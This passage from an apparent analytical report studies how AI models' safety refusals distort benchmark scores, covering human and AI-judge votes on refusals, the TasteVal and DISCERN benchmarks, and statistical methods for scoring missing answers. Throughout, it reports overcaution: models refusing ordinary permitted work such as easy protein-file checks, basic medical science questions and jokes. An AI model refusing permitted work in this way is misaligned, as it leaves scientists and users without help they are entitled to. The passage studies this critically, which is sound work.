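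People penalised refusals less when the prompt was clearly unsafe. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged prompts and 7% on the others. But 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal were not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Longer ethical refusals also won more often, with a win rate nine percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in length. A grader with an answer key would give long and short refusals the same mark.

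The classifier correctly labeled 88% of the replies in its test set. That set came from comparisons in which at least one reply contained a phrase like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so its accuracy on ordinary Arena replies could differ. If it mislabeled some normal answers as ethical refusals, the real refusals probably won less than 8% of their comparisons.

It is less certain how much of the difference the refusals caused. In a regression that controlled for the models involved, the length of the replies and their similarity to the prompt, an ethical refusal was 37 percentage points less likely to win. But prompts that attract refusals differ from other prompts, and Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch made no causal adjustment. Kireyev's study compares nearly identical prompts, one of which a model happened to refuse and the other of which it answered. In seven of the 13 combinations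 of model and dataset that gave precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. Those data include no votes, but the same method could separate the effect of a refusal from that of the prompt in Arena.

Arena prompts are general chat, so the results don't transfer directly to science. Only 2.7% of the replies were ethical refusals, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69 of the 100 public tasks in *Science Prediction Universe*. Arena voters also choose their own prompts and may accept that their request was inappropriate. A scientist judging replies to an ordinary protein-design task has less reason to reward a refusal, so the 8% figure may be too high for science.

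### AI judges are more lenient

Many evaluators use language models to judge written answers because human experts are slow and expensive. In a follow-up study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same Arena comparisons to two AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Ethical refusals won 31% of comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% among human voters.

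Those figures exaggerate the difference because the AI judges declared far fewer ties. Ethical refusals lost about as often when GPT-4o was the judge (50%) as when people were (51%), and the extra wins came from comparisons that people would have called ties. The table adjusts for this by counting a tie as half a win, and shows the approximate share of points that each type of reply earned.

| Type of reply | Human voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
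|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% |

The leniency is smaller on this measure, and it applies only to ethical refusals. GPT-4o treated technical refusals about as people did, and Llama was harsher on them. In Pasch's regressions too, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by more with human voters (32 percentage points) than with Llama (23) or GPT-4o (12). The 32 differs from the earlier 37 because this regression doesn't control for which model wrote the reply. Pasch suggests that models trained to favour safe behaviour also reward it when they judge other models, but the study doesn't test that explanation. Both judge models are also now old.

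A difference of this size could change a ranking. Suppose evaluators sent A's refusals in the three-model example to judges instead of counting them as forfeits, and the refusals earned the shares in the table. With human voters, B would come first with an average win rate of 0.55 to A's 0.54. With GPT-4o, A would lead by 0.58 to 0.53. The true figures would probably be worse for A, since the Arena shares include comparisons in which both models refused. Identifying refusals before judging and applying a stated rule to them is safer than letting the judge score them.

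### Leaving a model out of the panel

When a model refuses most of a benchmark, the evaluator may not report a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), an example from outside biology, tests how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. The model under test proposes each experiment, another AI agent carries it out, and the model uses the results to plan the next one. The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares the computing time a model needs to reach a given result with the time the best human expert needed. A multiplier of 2 means the model needed half as much.

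In their main experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models on eight tasks, with six runs per task. They left out Claude Fable 5.0 because it refused often on most of the tasks. They don't say why it refused, and some refusals may not have been about safety, since Anthropic also blocks some requests that could help build competing AI models. They still used Fable 5.0 to label how novel the submitted solutions were.

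Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks every time they received it. Jaffe and Sherburn treated that task as missing data and averaged the other seven, which gave multipliers of 2.30 for Opus 5.5 and 1.72 for Fable 5.1. Rescoring every model and the human experts on the same seven tasks lowered these figures only slightly, to 2.25 and 1.68, so leaving out the refused task gave neither model much of an advantage.

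Counting the refused task as a failure would have lowered Opus 5.5's score on their second measure, the performance multiplier, from 1.14 to about 0.63. That is well below the human experts and close to GPT-5.4, which scored 0.60. The performance multiplier compares a model's final result with the expert's, regardless of computing time. A task on which a model never beats a very simple baseline counts as 0.01, and the refused task would have counted the same. The measure combines tasks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one score near zero greatly lowers the overall result.

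### Best scores, averages and trends

Leaving a model out affects each panel-level estimate differently. Suppose an evaluator tests one new model each quarter, and the five models tested so far would score 40, 45, 50, 60 and 80 if they attempted every task. The newest model refuses half of the tasks, regardless of difficulty. The trend below is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the scores.

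| Treatment of the newest model | Best score | Average | Trend per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-attempt score | 80 | 55 | +9.5 |
| Left out of the panel | 60 | 48.75 | +6.5 |
| Refusals counted as zero | 60 | 47 | +1.5 |

Removing a model, as Huang and colleagues did with Fable 5 in DISCERN, can only lower the best score or leave it unchanged. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 has the highest compute multiplier, and Fable 5.0 probably wouldn't have beaten it, since its successor reached only 1.72. Claude Opus 4.8, which was already available when Fable 5.0 came out, scored 0.84. If Fable 5.0 was nearly as good as its successor, an AI model may have passed the human experts earlier than the published results show.

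Leaving a strong model out of a panel lowers the panel's average, and leaving out a weak one raises it. In a panel of n models with average m, removing a model that would have scored x changes the average by (m − x)/(n − 1), which is 6.25 points in the example.

The effect of a model's refusals on the trend depends mostly on when the model came out. The newest and oldest models have the most influence on the slope, and a model exactly in the middle has none. If the third model, rather than the fifth, had refused half of its tasks, counting those refusals as zero would have lowered the average by five points without changing the slope. If the first model had refused half instead, the trend would have looked steeper, at 13.5 points per quarter. On biology benchmarks, several of the models that refuse most are among the newest, so scoring refusals as zero could make safeguards look like a slowdown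 in scientific ability.

TasteVal's main finding is that the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn checked how much this depended on their choices by refitting the trend 1,000 times under each of several changes. Dropping the two newest models raised the median doubling time only from 2.7 to 3.0 months, but it weakened the evidence that progress had sped up at all. The acceleration was statistically significant in 82% of those refits, compared with at least 91% under every other change.

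None of these checks can show how Fable 5.0 would have affected the trend, because it has no score. It came out in June 2026, a little past the middle of the period since December, so its absence probably has a modest effect on the slope. An evaluator can show such a gap by marking the missing model's release date on the chart and refitting the trend with a low and a high guess for its score.

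## Are the refused tasks harder? Claude Fable 5 on the DISCERN benchmark

An answered-only score is accurate if the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. Evaluators can't observe that directly, but they can check whether other models scored lower on the refused tasks. Huang and colleagues did this for Claude Fable 5 and concluded that difficulty doesn't adequately explain its refusals. Another check, using their published scores, suggests that Claude Opus 5, at least, did worse on the tasks Fable 5 refused.

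### What Fable 5 answered

DISCERN's tasks use public datasets from eight areas of life science, called tracks, including cystic fibrosis genetics, single-cell RNA sequencing and protein stability. At the first level, the agent checks data. At the second, it runs an analysis that can go wrong without showing an error. In one such task, the agent maps a chemical mark that covers long stretches of the genome. The software's default setting suits short peaks, so it breaks the long stretches into fragments and finds only about half the marked region. At the third level, the agent receives a file of evidence and may propose a hypothesis, which other models then criticise over three rounds.

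| Level | Tasks | Answered | Refused | Never run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: data checking | 79 | 50 | 29 | 0 |
| 2: analysis | 102 | 58 | 44 | 0 |
| 3: hypotheses | 22 | 2 | 5 | 15 |

Fable 5 answered 108 of the 181 tasks at the first two levels (59.7%). It answered 2 of the 22 third-level tasks (9.1%), but Huang and colleagues ran only seven of those because they had a rule for stopping after refusals. The 9.1% therefore doesn't measure how often Fable 5 refused, and their test of difficulty uses only the first two levels.

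### Scoring difficulty with the other eight models

Each task at these levels has a score from 0 to 3 for each of the eight ranked models. Huang and colleagues define a task's difficulty as the share of the available points that those models missed:

d = 1 − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈) / 24

If six models get full marks and two get nothing, the difficulty is 1 − 18/24, or 0.25. A task that all eight solve perfectly has a difficulty of 0. The formula leaves out Fable 5's own scores, which exist only for the tasks it answered.

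This measures how well the other models did, which can differ from how hard a scientist would find the task. For example, a task can count as hard even when nothing is wrong with its data, because the models correctly accepted the data in only 19 of 64 first-level evaluations with clean datasets.

The eight models earned about 69% of the points on the tasks Fable 5 refused and 74% on those it answered, which gives average difficulties of 0.309 and 0.262. Huang and colleagues compared the two groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the tasks by difficulty and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The p-value was 0.47, meaning that if refusals were unrelated to difficulty and the tasks were independent, a difference at least this large would appear about 47% of the time.

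They also sorted the tasks into fifths by difficulty. If Fable 5 refused tasks because they were hard, the refusal rate should rise with each harder fifth. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Fifth of tasks | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 18 of 37 | 48.6% |
| Second | 10 of 36 | 27.8% |
| Third | 12 of 36 | 33.3% |
| Fourth | 15 of 36 | 41.7% |
| Hardest | 18 of 36 | 50.0% |

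Fable 5 refused the easiest tasks almost as often as the hardest, which is good evidence that it wasn't simply refusing whatever was difficult. But the refusal rate rises steadily from the second-easiest fifth of tasks onwards. These differences could be chance, since a chi-squared test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.23, so the table doesn't show whether refusals depend on difficulty.

### Comparing tasks within a track

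Some tracks are harder than others, so the overall comparison could reflect which tracks Fable 5 refused rather than which tasks it refused within each track. Huang and colleagues therefore looked at the 93 tasks in the four tracks where it answered some tasks and refused others. They subtracted the track's average difficulty from each task's difficulty, then compared the refused and answered tasks again.

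Within these tracks, the refused tasks were slightly easier than the answered ones, by 0.043 when all the tasks are pooled and by 0.072 when each track counts equally. Overall, the refused tasks were slightly harder, so that difference must come from differences between tracks.

This comparison has its own weakness because it doesn't separate the two levels. The eight models averaged 74.1 at the first level and 68.4 at the second. If Fable 5 refused the first level of a track and answered the second, the refused tasks would tend to look easier for that reason alone. It also leaves out 88 tasks in the other four tracks, each of which Fable 5 either answered in full or refused in full.

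### Refusals came in blocks

The type of task predicts Fable 5's refusals much better than difficulty does. The 181 tasks form 32 families: the eight first-level sets and 24 kinds of second-level analysis. Fable 5 refused every task in 12 families, none in 16, and some in the other four. If it had refused each task independently with a 40% chance, we would expect it to refuse every task in fewer than one family and none in about three.

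The benchmark's design suggests an explanation. All the tasks in a family share a prompt, so that the wording doesn't reveal which datasets contain a defect. A filter that reacts to the prompt would therefore treat the whole family alike. The prompt can't be the only factor, because four families were mixed. In those, the data or the agent's own steps may have made the difference. Huang and colleagues note that their results don't identify the mechanism.

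Two task families show that difficulty had little effect on refusals. In the first-level protein tasks, the agent checks whether a structure file for a small, well-studied protein is ready for calculating how a mutation affects its stability. Typical defects are missing atoms and leftover water molecules. The tasks are easy, with an average difficulty of 0.125, but Fable 5 refused all ten. A filter may have classified them as protein design, since molecular design was one of the areas Anthropic kept blocking after it loosened the biology safeguards in August.

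Fable 5 answered all four tasks in a much harder family (average difficulty 0.672). These tasks involve linking a disease to predicted gene activity, and the genetic variants in the data have to match those in the prediction model. On the version with no planted defect, two of the eight models produced a table of results that looked complete, even though no usable variants had gone into the calculation.

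Some refused tasks were very easy. According to the paper's text, all eight models solved four of them perfectly, but a figure caption gives the number as six. The caption also gives slightly different difficulties for the two families above (0.144 and 0.667). The text is probably right, because its figure of 0.672 matches the average score of 32.8 reported elsewhere in the paper for the gene-activity family. The caption's numbers may come from an earlier stage of the study, when there were only six comparison models. That would explain the higher count, since more tasks would have been solved perfectly by all six models than by all eight.

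Fable 5's refusals cluster by subject in medicine too. Okonkwo and colleagues found that on two medical exams it mostly refused questions about basic science and the mechanisms of disease. On RareBench, it refused nearly all cases of inherited metabolic disease but not cases of adult-onset autoimmune disease.

The set of refused tasks may also depend on the harness, the software that runs the agent. In LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of one benchmark's tasks in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. It refused more often in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tested. Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern outside biosecurity, so evaluators can't correct for the harness with a single adjustment. DISCERN ran Fable 5 in one harness, and another might have produced a different set of refusals.

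### Why the test doesn't show that refusals are random

A p-value of 0.47 means the test didn't detect a difference in difficulty, which is much weaker than showing there isn't one. If the difficulty scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.04 to 0.14, even with 181 independent tasks. The refused tasks could be slightly easier than the answered ones or considerably harder.

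Small score differences between the two groups of tasks matter because Fable 5 refused so many tasks. If its scores on the two groups differed by 4.7 points, as the other models' scores did on average, its answered-only score would be about 1.9 points too high. If they differed by 14 points, it would be about 5.6 points too high. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 at the second level is only 2.1 points, so the test can't rule out an error large enough to erase it.

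The interval is wider still because the tasks aren't independent. Tasks in the same family share a method and usually a dataset, and in 28 of the 32 families Fable 5 either refused every task or answered every task. The test therefore has closer to 32 observations than 181. For this reason, Huang and colleagues call it a descriptive diagnostic and warn that it doesn't make Fable 5's scores comparable with those of models that answered everything.

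They also tried a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of refusal changed with difficulty, holding the track and level constant. It failed because of separation, which means that some combination of predictors perfectly predicts the outcome. For example, Fable 5 refused every first-level protein task, so the regression keeps fitting better as the predicted odds of refusal for that group grow towards infinity. The software never reaches a final answer, and the odds ratio it prints depends partly on when it stops.

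Huang and colleagues were right to discard the result. A penalised regression, which discourages extreme estimates, would have produced finite numbers but couldn't have added much information. If Fable 5 refused every task in a family, we can't tell from that family whether the model would have answered an easier task of the same kind.

### Three ways to read the same run

The table compares Fable 5's results under different scoring rules with those of the two strongest models at the first two levels. The row that counts refusals as zero is an estimate, calculated by multiplying each answered-only score by coverage. It also counts the 15 tasks that were never run as refusals.

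| Model and rule | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, answered-only | 83.3 | 83.8 | 76.1 | None |
| Fable 5, refusals as zero | about 53 | about 48 | about 7 | about 14 at most |
| Fable 5, with Opus 5 filling the gaps | 81.9 | 79.1 | 65.9 | 74.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 78.1 |

On the tasks it answered, Fable 5 scored higher than any ranked model at the second and third levels. The third-level score comes from only two tasks, so it means very little. The second-level score comes from 58 tasks and looks more impressive.

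Counting refusals as zero lowers the overall score especially sharply because DISCERN takes the geometric mean of each track's three level scores, which is zero if any of them is zero, and then averages the eight tracks. Fable 5 has third-level results in at most two tracks, so at least six would score zero. Even if it did as well as usual on the first two levels of the remaining tracks, its overall score would be only about 14. That score would mostly reflect the formula and the decision to stop running third-level tasks.

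### What the replay reveals about the answered tasks

Huang and colleagues built the third row after the evaluation was over, in what they call a replay. They kept Fable 5's scores on the tasks it had answered and used Opus 5's recorded scores for the rest. That required 92 results from Opus 5, of which 29 were at the first level, 44 at the second and 19 at the third. (Opus 5 had no result for one third-level task because it hadn't met the entry condition.)

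The replay and Opus 5's own row therefore contain the same scores on every task Fable 5 refused, so any difference between the rows must come from the tasks Fable 5 answered. At the first level, the replay scores 3.4 points lower than Opus 5, so Opus 5 must have done better than Fable 5 on those tasks.

That gap can be estimated. Fable 5's first-level score averages five tracks, and the 50 tasks it answered are consistent with five complete tracks of ten tasks each. Those tracks make up five eighths of the first-level score, so a 3.4-point difference overall means a difference of about 5.4 points on those tracks. Opus 5 would then have averaged about 89 on the tracks where Fable 5 averaged 83.3, and about 80 on the three tracks that Fable 5 refused.

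The same calculation is rougher at the second level, where DISCERN weights families equally within a track. If the answered tasks carry about 57% of the weight, matching their share of the task count, Opus 5 averaged about 88 on them and about 73 on the refused ones. Fable 5's 83.8 is higher than any ranked model's score on the full set of tasks, but lower than Opus 5's score on nearly the same tasks Fable 5 answered.

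For Opus 5, the refused tasks were roughly 9 points harder at the first level and 15 at the second. The difficulty test found a gap of only 4.7 points, partly because it averaged eight models and partly because it weighted all tasks equally, while the leaderboard weights tracks equally. To find out whether refusals distort a published score, an evaluator should test difficulty with the same weights as the score.

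If Fable 5 had trailed Opus 5 by the same margin on the refused tasks as on the answered ones, it would have scored about 80 at the first level and 77 at the second. That would put it third at the second level instead of first. The assumption of an equal margin may be wrong, and a gap of about five points between the two models is uncertain because each has only one recorded result per task. But the evidence for Fable 5's apparent lead is even weaker, because it comes from comparing averages over different tasks.

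Okonkwo and colleagues make a similar comparison when they conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats every other model on all eight of their medical benchmarks once refusals are left out. Rescoring the other models on only the questions Fable 5 answered would show how much of that advantage comes from which questions were counted.

The replay's overall score is only 0.7 points below Opus 5's because a gain of 2.9 points at the third level partly offsets the losses at the first two. That gain comes entirely from the two hypothesis tasks that Fable 5 answered, and it adds about one point to the overall score.

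### Why the replay isn't a real fallback

Nobody ran the combined system that the replay describes. Opus 5 started each task from the beginning, with nothing carried over from Fable 5's attempt. In a real fallback, the second model may take over partway through and inherit files, code or mistakes from the first.

The replay assumes that Fable 5 would have refused the 15 third-level tasks that were never run. It answered two of the seven it did receive, so it might have answered some of the others, which would have changed both the third-level score and the cost.

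The choice of replacement model matters too. A replay with Opus 4.8, the fallback model when Fable 5 launched, would probably score lower.

The replay gives a rough idea of cost. At list prices, it cost $1.17 per task, compared with $1.34 for Opus 5 alone, even counting the cost of Fable 5's attempts at tasks it then refused. Fable 5 costs twice as much per token but used far fewer tokens. On these figures, trying Fable 5 first would save about 13% and give a slightly lower score.

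A direct test would be to run Fable 5 on the same tasks under Anthropic's programme for verified life scientists, but Huang and colleagues report no such results.

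## Estimating scores from incomplete answers

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 tasks, 60 in genomics and 40 that are close to virology. A model answers 55 of the genomics tasks and gets 44 right, but answers only 10 of the other 40 and gets 4 right. With 48 right answers out of 65, it scores 73.8% if only answered tasks count and 48% if refusals count as failures. A rival model answers all 100 tasks and gets 67 right. The first model could be better or worse than the rival, depending on how it would have done on the 35 tasks it refused.

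Statisticians have several methods for dealing with missing results like these. The table shows what they give for the first model.

| Method | Score | Assumption about the 35 refused tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest possible scores | 48% to 83% | None |
| Reweighting by field | 64% | The model would do as well as on the tasks it answered in the same field |
| Prediction from the rival's results | About 67% | The model would do about as well as the rival |
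| Answered-only score | 73.8% | The model would do as well as on all the tasks it answered |
| Refusal-as-failure score | 48% | The model would fail them all |

### Three kinds of missing data

The right method depends on why the answers are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, following Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*.

Data are missing completely at random if every result has the same chance of being missing, as it would if a filter blocked tasks by lottery. If this were true of the example, the 65 answered tasks would be a random sample of the benchmark, and 73.8% would be a fair estimate of the full-attempt score. The condition fails because the model refused 8% of the genomics tasks and 75% of the others.

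Data are, confusingly, called "missing at random" if the chance of being missing depends only on things the evaluator has recorded. A filter that blocks a random three quarters of virology-adjacent tasks fits this description. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. If someone recorded the surface for each weighing, an analyst can correct for it.

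In the remaining case, data are missing not at random, meaning that the chance that a result is missing depends on something nobody recorded, possibly the result itself. For instance, the filter might block the virology-adjacent tasks that need the most detailed reasoning. If those are also the hardest, the ten tasks it let through would make the model look too good. Recording more about each task, such as its wording and the methods it requires, can sometimes turn this case into the previous one.

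An evaluator can often rule out the possibility that refusals occur at random by comparing refusal rates between fields, as here. The benchmark results alone can't distinguish the other two cases, because that would require the missing answers.

Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the cause of missing data. For the most common statistical methods, the data must be missing at random, and the process that removes them must be unrelated to the quantity being estimated. The second condition is doubtful for AI models, because if a developer puts stricter filters on its more capable models, the refusal rate is itself evidence of ability.

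### The lowest and highest possible scores

The safest method assumes nothing about the refused tasks. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed that an average with missing values still has a lowest and a highest possible value, as long as each value has a known minimum and maximum. If a model refuses a share r of the tasks and averages A on the rest, its limits are:

lowest = (1 − r)A + r × (minimum task score)

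highest = (1 − r)A + r × (maximum task score)

In the example, the model earned 48 of 100 possible points on the 65 tasks it answered. The 35 tasks it refused could add between 0 and 35 points, so its score if it had attempted every task would be between 48% and 83%.

Manski illustrated the method with a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985. Six months later they found 64 of them again, and 21 of those had a home. The share of all 106 who had a home was therefore between 21/106 (20%), if none of the 42 missing men had one, and 63/106 (59%), if all of them did. Before this, economists had mostly assumed that the missing people resembled the ones they had found, or modeled who goes missing.

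The distance between the limits is the refusal rate multiplied by the range of the scale. It doesn't depend on how well the model did, and a larger benchmark doesn't reduce it if the model refuses the same share of tasks. The limits are twice as far apart on a scale from −1 to 1 as on a scale from 0 to 1. *Science Prediction Universe* uses a scale from −1 to 1, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of its 100 public tasks. If the model had attempted all of them, its score could have been anywhere from about −0.34 to 0.78.

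The limits are also wide for Claude Fable 5 in medicine. Okonkwo and colleagues found that it refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on their eight benchmarks, so the gap between its limits ranges from 8 to 99 points. On the MedQA exam questions, its score could be anywhere from 79.7% to 97.1%. All three comparison models scored within that range, so Fable 5 could rank anywhere from first to last of the four.

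Limits this wide accurately describe what the evaluator knows, even though they can look useless. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that, except in special cases, researchers can get a single figure from a survey with missing responses only by making untestable assumptions. An evaluator can still narrow the limits by adding assumptions that most readers would accept. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a "vast middle ground" between assuming nothing and assuming enough to get a single figure.

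For instance, an evaluator might assume that the model would get between 60% and 90% of the refused genomics tasks right, and between 20% and 60% of the refused virology-adjacent ones. The limits then narrow to 57% and 70.5%. A reader who finds those assumptions too optimistic can change them and recalculate.

Another useful check is how well the model would have to do on the refused tasks to change the conclusion. It would need to get 19 of the 35 right to match the rival's 67%. If it got four of the five genomics tasks, it would need 15 of the other 30, or 50%. It got 40% of the virology-adjacent tasks it answered, but there were only ten of those, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and a tie is quite possible.

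Upper and lower limits have been rare in AI evaluation, but *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applied them to refusals. The paper tested whether AI judges give the same verdict when their instructions are reworded. In one task, choosing the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the requests. Those refusals left 130 pairs of verdicts incomplete, so the share of pairs with matching verdicts could be from 48.6% to 74.6%.

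That study measured consistency rather than scientific ability. Scientific benchmarks don't yet seem to publish upper and lower limits on scores to account for refusals, but readers can calculate them for any benchmark that reports coverage. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's perfect answered-only score on ABC-Bench's Fragment Design becomes a range from 42% to 100%.

### Comparing models on shared tasks

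An evaluator who only wants to compare two models can average the difference between their scores on the tasks both answered. In the example, the rival also got 48 of the 65 shared tasks right, so the models tie. The rival's overall score of 67% had looked worse than the first model's 73.8% because it included the 35 tasks the first model refused, of which the rival got only 19 right.

This comparison doesn't require guessing the results on refused tasks, because it applies only to the tasks both models answered. It also reduces noise, because an unusually hard task lowers both scores. If each model gets six shared tasks right that the other gets wrong, the standard error of the difference is about 5.3 percentage points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks would give about 7.7.

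However, the shared tasks have a different mix of subjects from the full benchmark. Genomics makes up 60% of the full set and 85% of the shared set, which favors a model that is good at genomics and poor at virology. A tie on the shared tasks is therefore little help in deciding which model a virologist should use.

Comparing more models leaves fewer tasks that all of them answered. If three models each refuse 35% of tasks at random, all three answer only about 27% of them. Evaluators can keep more tasks by comparing the models two at a time, but each pair then has its own set of shared tasks. As a result, model A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, even if none of the comparisons contains an error.

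Bellibatlu and colleagues checked whether refusals had distorted their results. Three Claude judges had answered different numbers of the 250 COVID-19 questions, so the researchers recalculated the judges' scores using only the 187 questions that all three had answered in both wordings. No score changed by more than 0.008, so the differences between those judges didn't come from which questions they had answered.

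They also noticed that rewording an instruction sometimes changed whether a judge refused, so the experiment itself affected which results were missing. The check can't fix this problem, which evaluators could also face when they compare two prompts or two harnesses on a scientific benchmark. If they then looked only at tasks answered in both conditions, they would miss part of the effect they want to measure.

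### Reweighting the answered tasks

The first model's answered-only score gives too much weight to genomics because that is where most of its answers are. Reweighting restores the proportions of the original benchmark. The evaluator calculates the score in each field, multiplies it by the field's share of all tasks and adds up the results:

0.6 × (44/55) + 0.4 × (4/10) = 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64

The same calculation can work task by task. Each answered task counts in proportion to how unlikely the model was to answer it. The model answered a quarter of the virology-adjacent tasks, so each of those answers counts four times. Each genomics answer counts 60/55 times. In symbols, if task i has score xᵢ and probability pᵢ of getting an answer, the estimate for a benchmark of N tasks is:

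(1/N) × the sum of xᵢ/pᵢ over the answered tasks

This version, called inverse probability weighting, is more flexible because the probability of answering can depend on several things at once. An evaluator could estimate it from the field, the words in the prompt and the type of data file, and repeated runs can help too. If a model answers a task in three runs out of ten, its probability of answering is roughly 0.3. Repeated runs would suit some ABC-Bench samples, which models refused in some runs and answered in others.

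Reweighting is correct only if the data are missing at random, given the information the evaluator used to calculate the weights. In the example, it assumes that the 30 refused virology-adjacent tasks are no harder for the model than the 10 it answered.

The evaluator can test reweighting on the rival, whose answers to all 100 tasks are available. Say the rival's results on the shared tasks split the same way, with 44 right in genomics and 4 in virology. If the evaluator hides the rival's answers to the 35 tasks that the first model refused and reweights the rest, the estimated score is 64%. The rival's real score is 67%, so the estimate is three points too low. The error for the first model could be different, but a large error for the rival would be a good reason to distrust the method.

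Reweighting also makes a score noisier. One more right answer in virology would raise the estimate by four points. The standard error is about 7 points, compared with about 5.5 for the answered-only score, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 78%. That is almost as wide as the range from 48% to 83%, which needed no assumption about the refused tasks. (The confidence interval allows for the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark, and the limits don't yet.)

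Survey researchers have used both forms of reweighting for decades. No published scientific benchmark seems to have used them to correct for safety refusals.

### When a model refuses a whole category

If the model had refused all 40 virology-adjacent tasks, the evaluator would have no virology score to multiply by 0.4. The task-by-task formula would also fail, because it would divide by a probability of zero. Some software would drop virology and rescale the other weights to add up to one, which gives 80%, the genomics score.

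When a filter blocks every question in a field, reweighting the remaining answers can't correct the estimate, because they contain no information about that field. More runs don't help either if the filter blocks the field every time. The same problem occurred on DISCERN, where Fable 5 refused every task in some families.

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023), a statistics paper about estimating the results of decisions from past data, offers a compromise. It reweights the results wherever there is some chance of observing them and uses the lowest and highest possible values everywhere else. For the model that refuses all the virology-adjacent tasks, the genomics tasks contribute 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 points, and the virology-adjacent tasks contribute between 0 and 40. The full-attempt score is then between 48% and 88%, a slightly narrower range than the 44% to 89% obtained without any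 assumptions.

A field with almost no answers can be more misleading than one with none, because the software still produces a score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) studied bias audits, which often discard refusals before checking the remaining answers for prejudice. In one of its datasets, Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. If an auditor reweighted the answers to compensate for the refusals, each of the two remaining answers about North Koreans would count 30 times, so a single odd reply could decide the result for the whole group.

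Evaluators should publish the number of answers in each field along with a reweighted score. They could also set a minimum in advance, say ten answers, and give upper and lower limits on the score for any field with fewer.

### What exam research found about skipped questions

Researchers who study human exams have argued for fifty years about how to score the questions that people skip. Much of their work uses item response theory, which gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability:

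P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the opposing model. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a person whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

*Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters when there are Omitted Responses* (Lord, 1974) concludes that skipped questions "cannot properly be treated as wrong" when estimating ability. Someone who skips a question might have answered it correctly. Many testing programmes counted skipped questions as wrong anyway. *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)* (Rose, von Davier and Xu, 2010) reports that most international studies treated omitted answers as either wrong or missing, and compares both approaches with methods that model the omissions.

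In *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, Pohl and Becker (2020) simulated 3,000 people with known abilities taking a 32-question test. They removed answers according to different rules and tried three ways of scoring the rest. The third estimates each person's general tendency to skip questions and takes it into account. The table shows the error in average ability, in standard deviations of ability, when about 30% of answers are missing.

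| Which answers are missing | Counted as wrong | Left out | Tendency to skip modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers equally | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong answers three times as often as right ones | −0.38 | +0.45 | +0.44 |
| Only wrong answers | 0.00 | +0.96 | +0.93 |
| Depends on the person's tendency to skip | −0.93 | +0.04 | 0.00 |

No method is accurate in every row. Counting skipped questions as wrong is exactly right when people skip only questions they would have failed, but it is very inaccurate in the first and last rows. The sophisticated method barely improves on leaving out the skipped questions unless its assumption is true.

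The last two rows also look almost identical to an analyst. Pohl and Becker found that the gaps between the methods' estimates were about the same in both, as was the statistical model's fit, yet the correct averages differ by nearly one standard deviation. An evaluator therefore can't run all three methods and use the data to choose between them.

Some researchers defend counting skipped questions as wrong. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* argues that one can't rule out this method in general. It usually makes average scores too low, but the popular alternative usually makes them too high, sometimes by at least as much. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* found that the appropriate method can vary within one exam. In that 2014 analysis, ability strongly affected whether people answered a set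 of mostly mathematical questions, so penalising a blank was reasonable there. Ability had little effect on whether they answered questions in the logic and verbal sections.

PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, has changed how it scores missing answers. According to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, it counted them all as wrong until 2012. Since 2015, it has treated questions that students didn't reach as if they had never been asked, but it still counts skipped ones as wrong. The choice can noticeably affect some countries' results. Researchers disagree partly over what the test is for, since some see blanks as a matter of scoring policy rather than missing data. Evaluators who want to know what a product delivers can make the same argument for counting refusals as zero.

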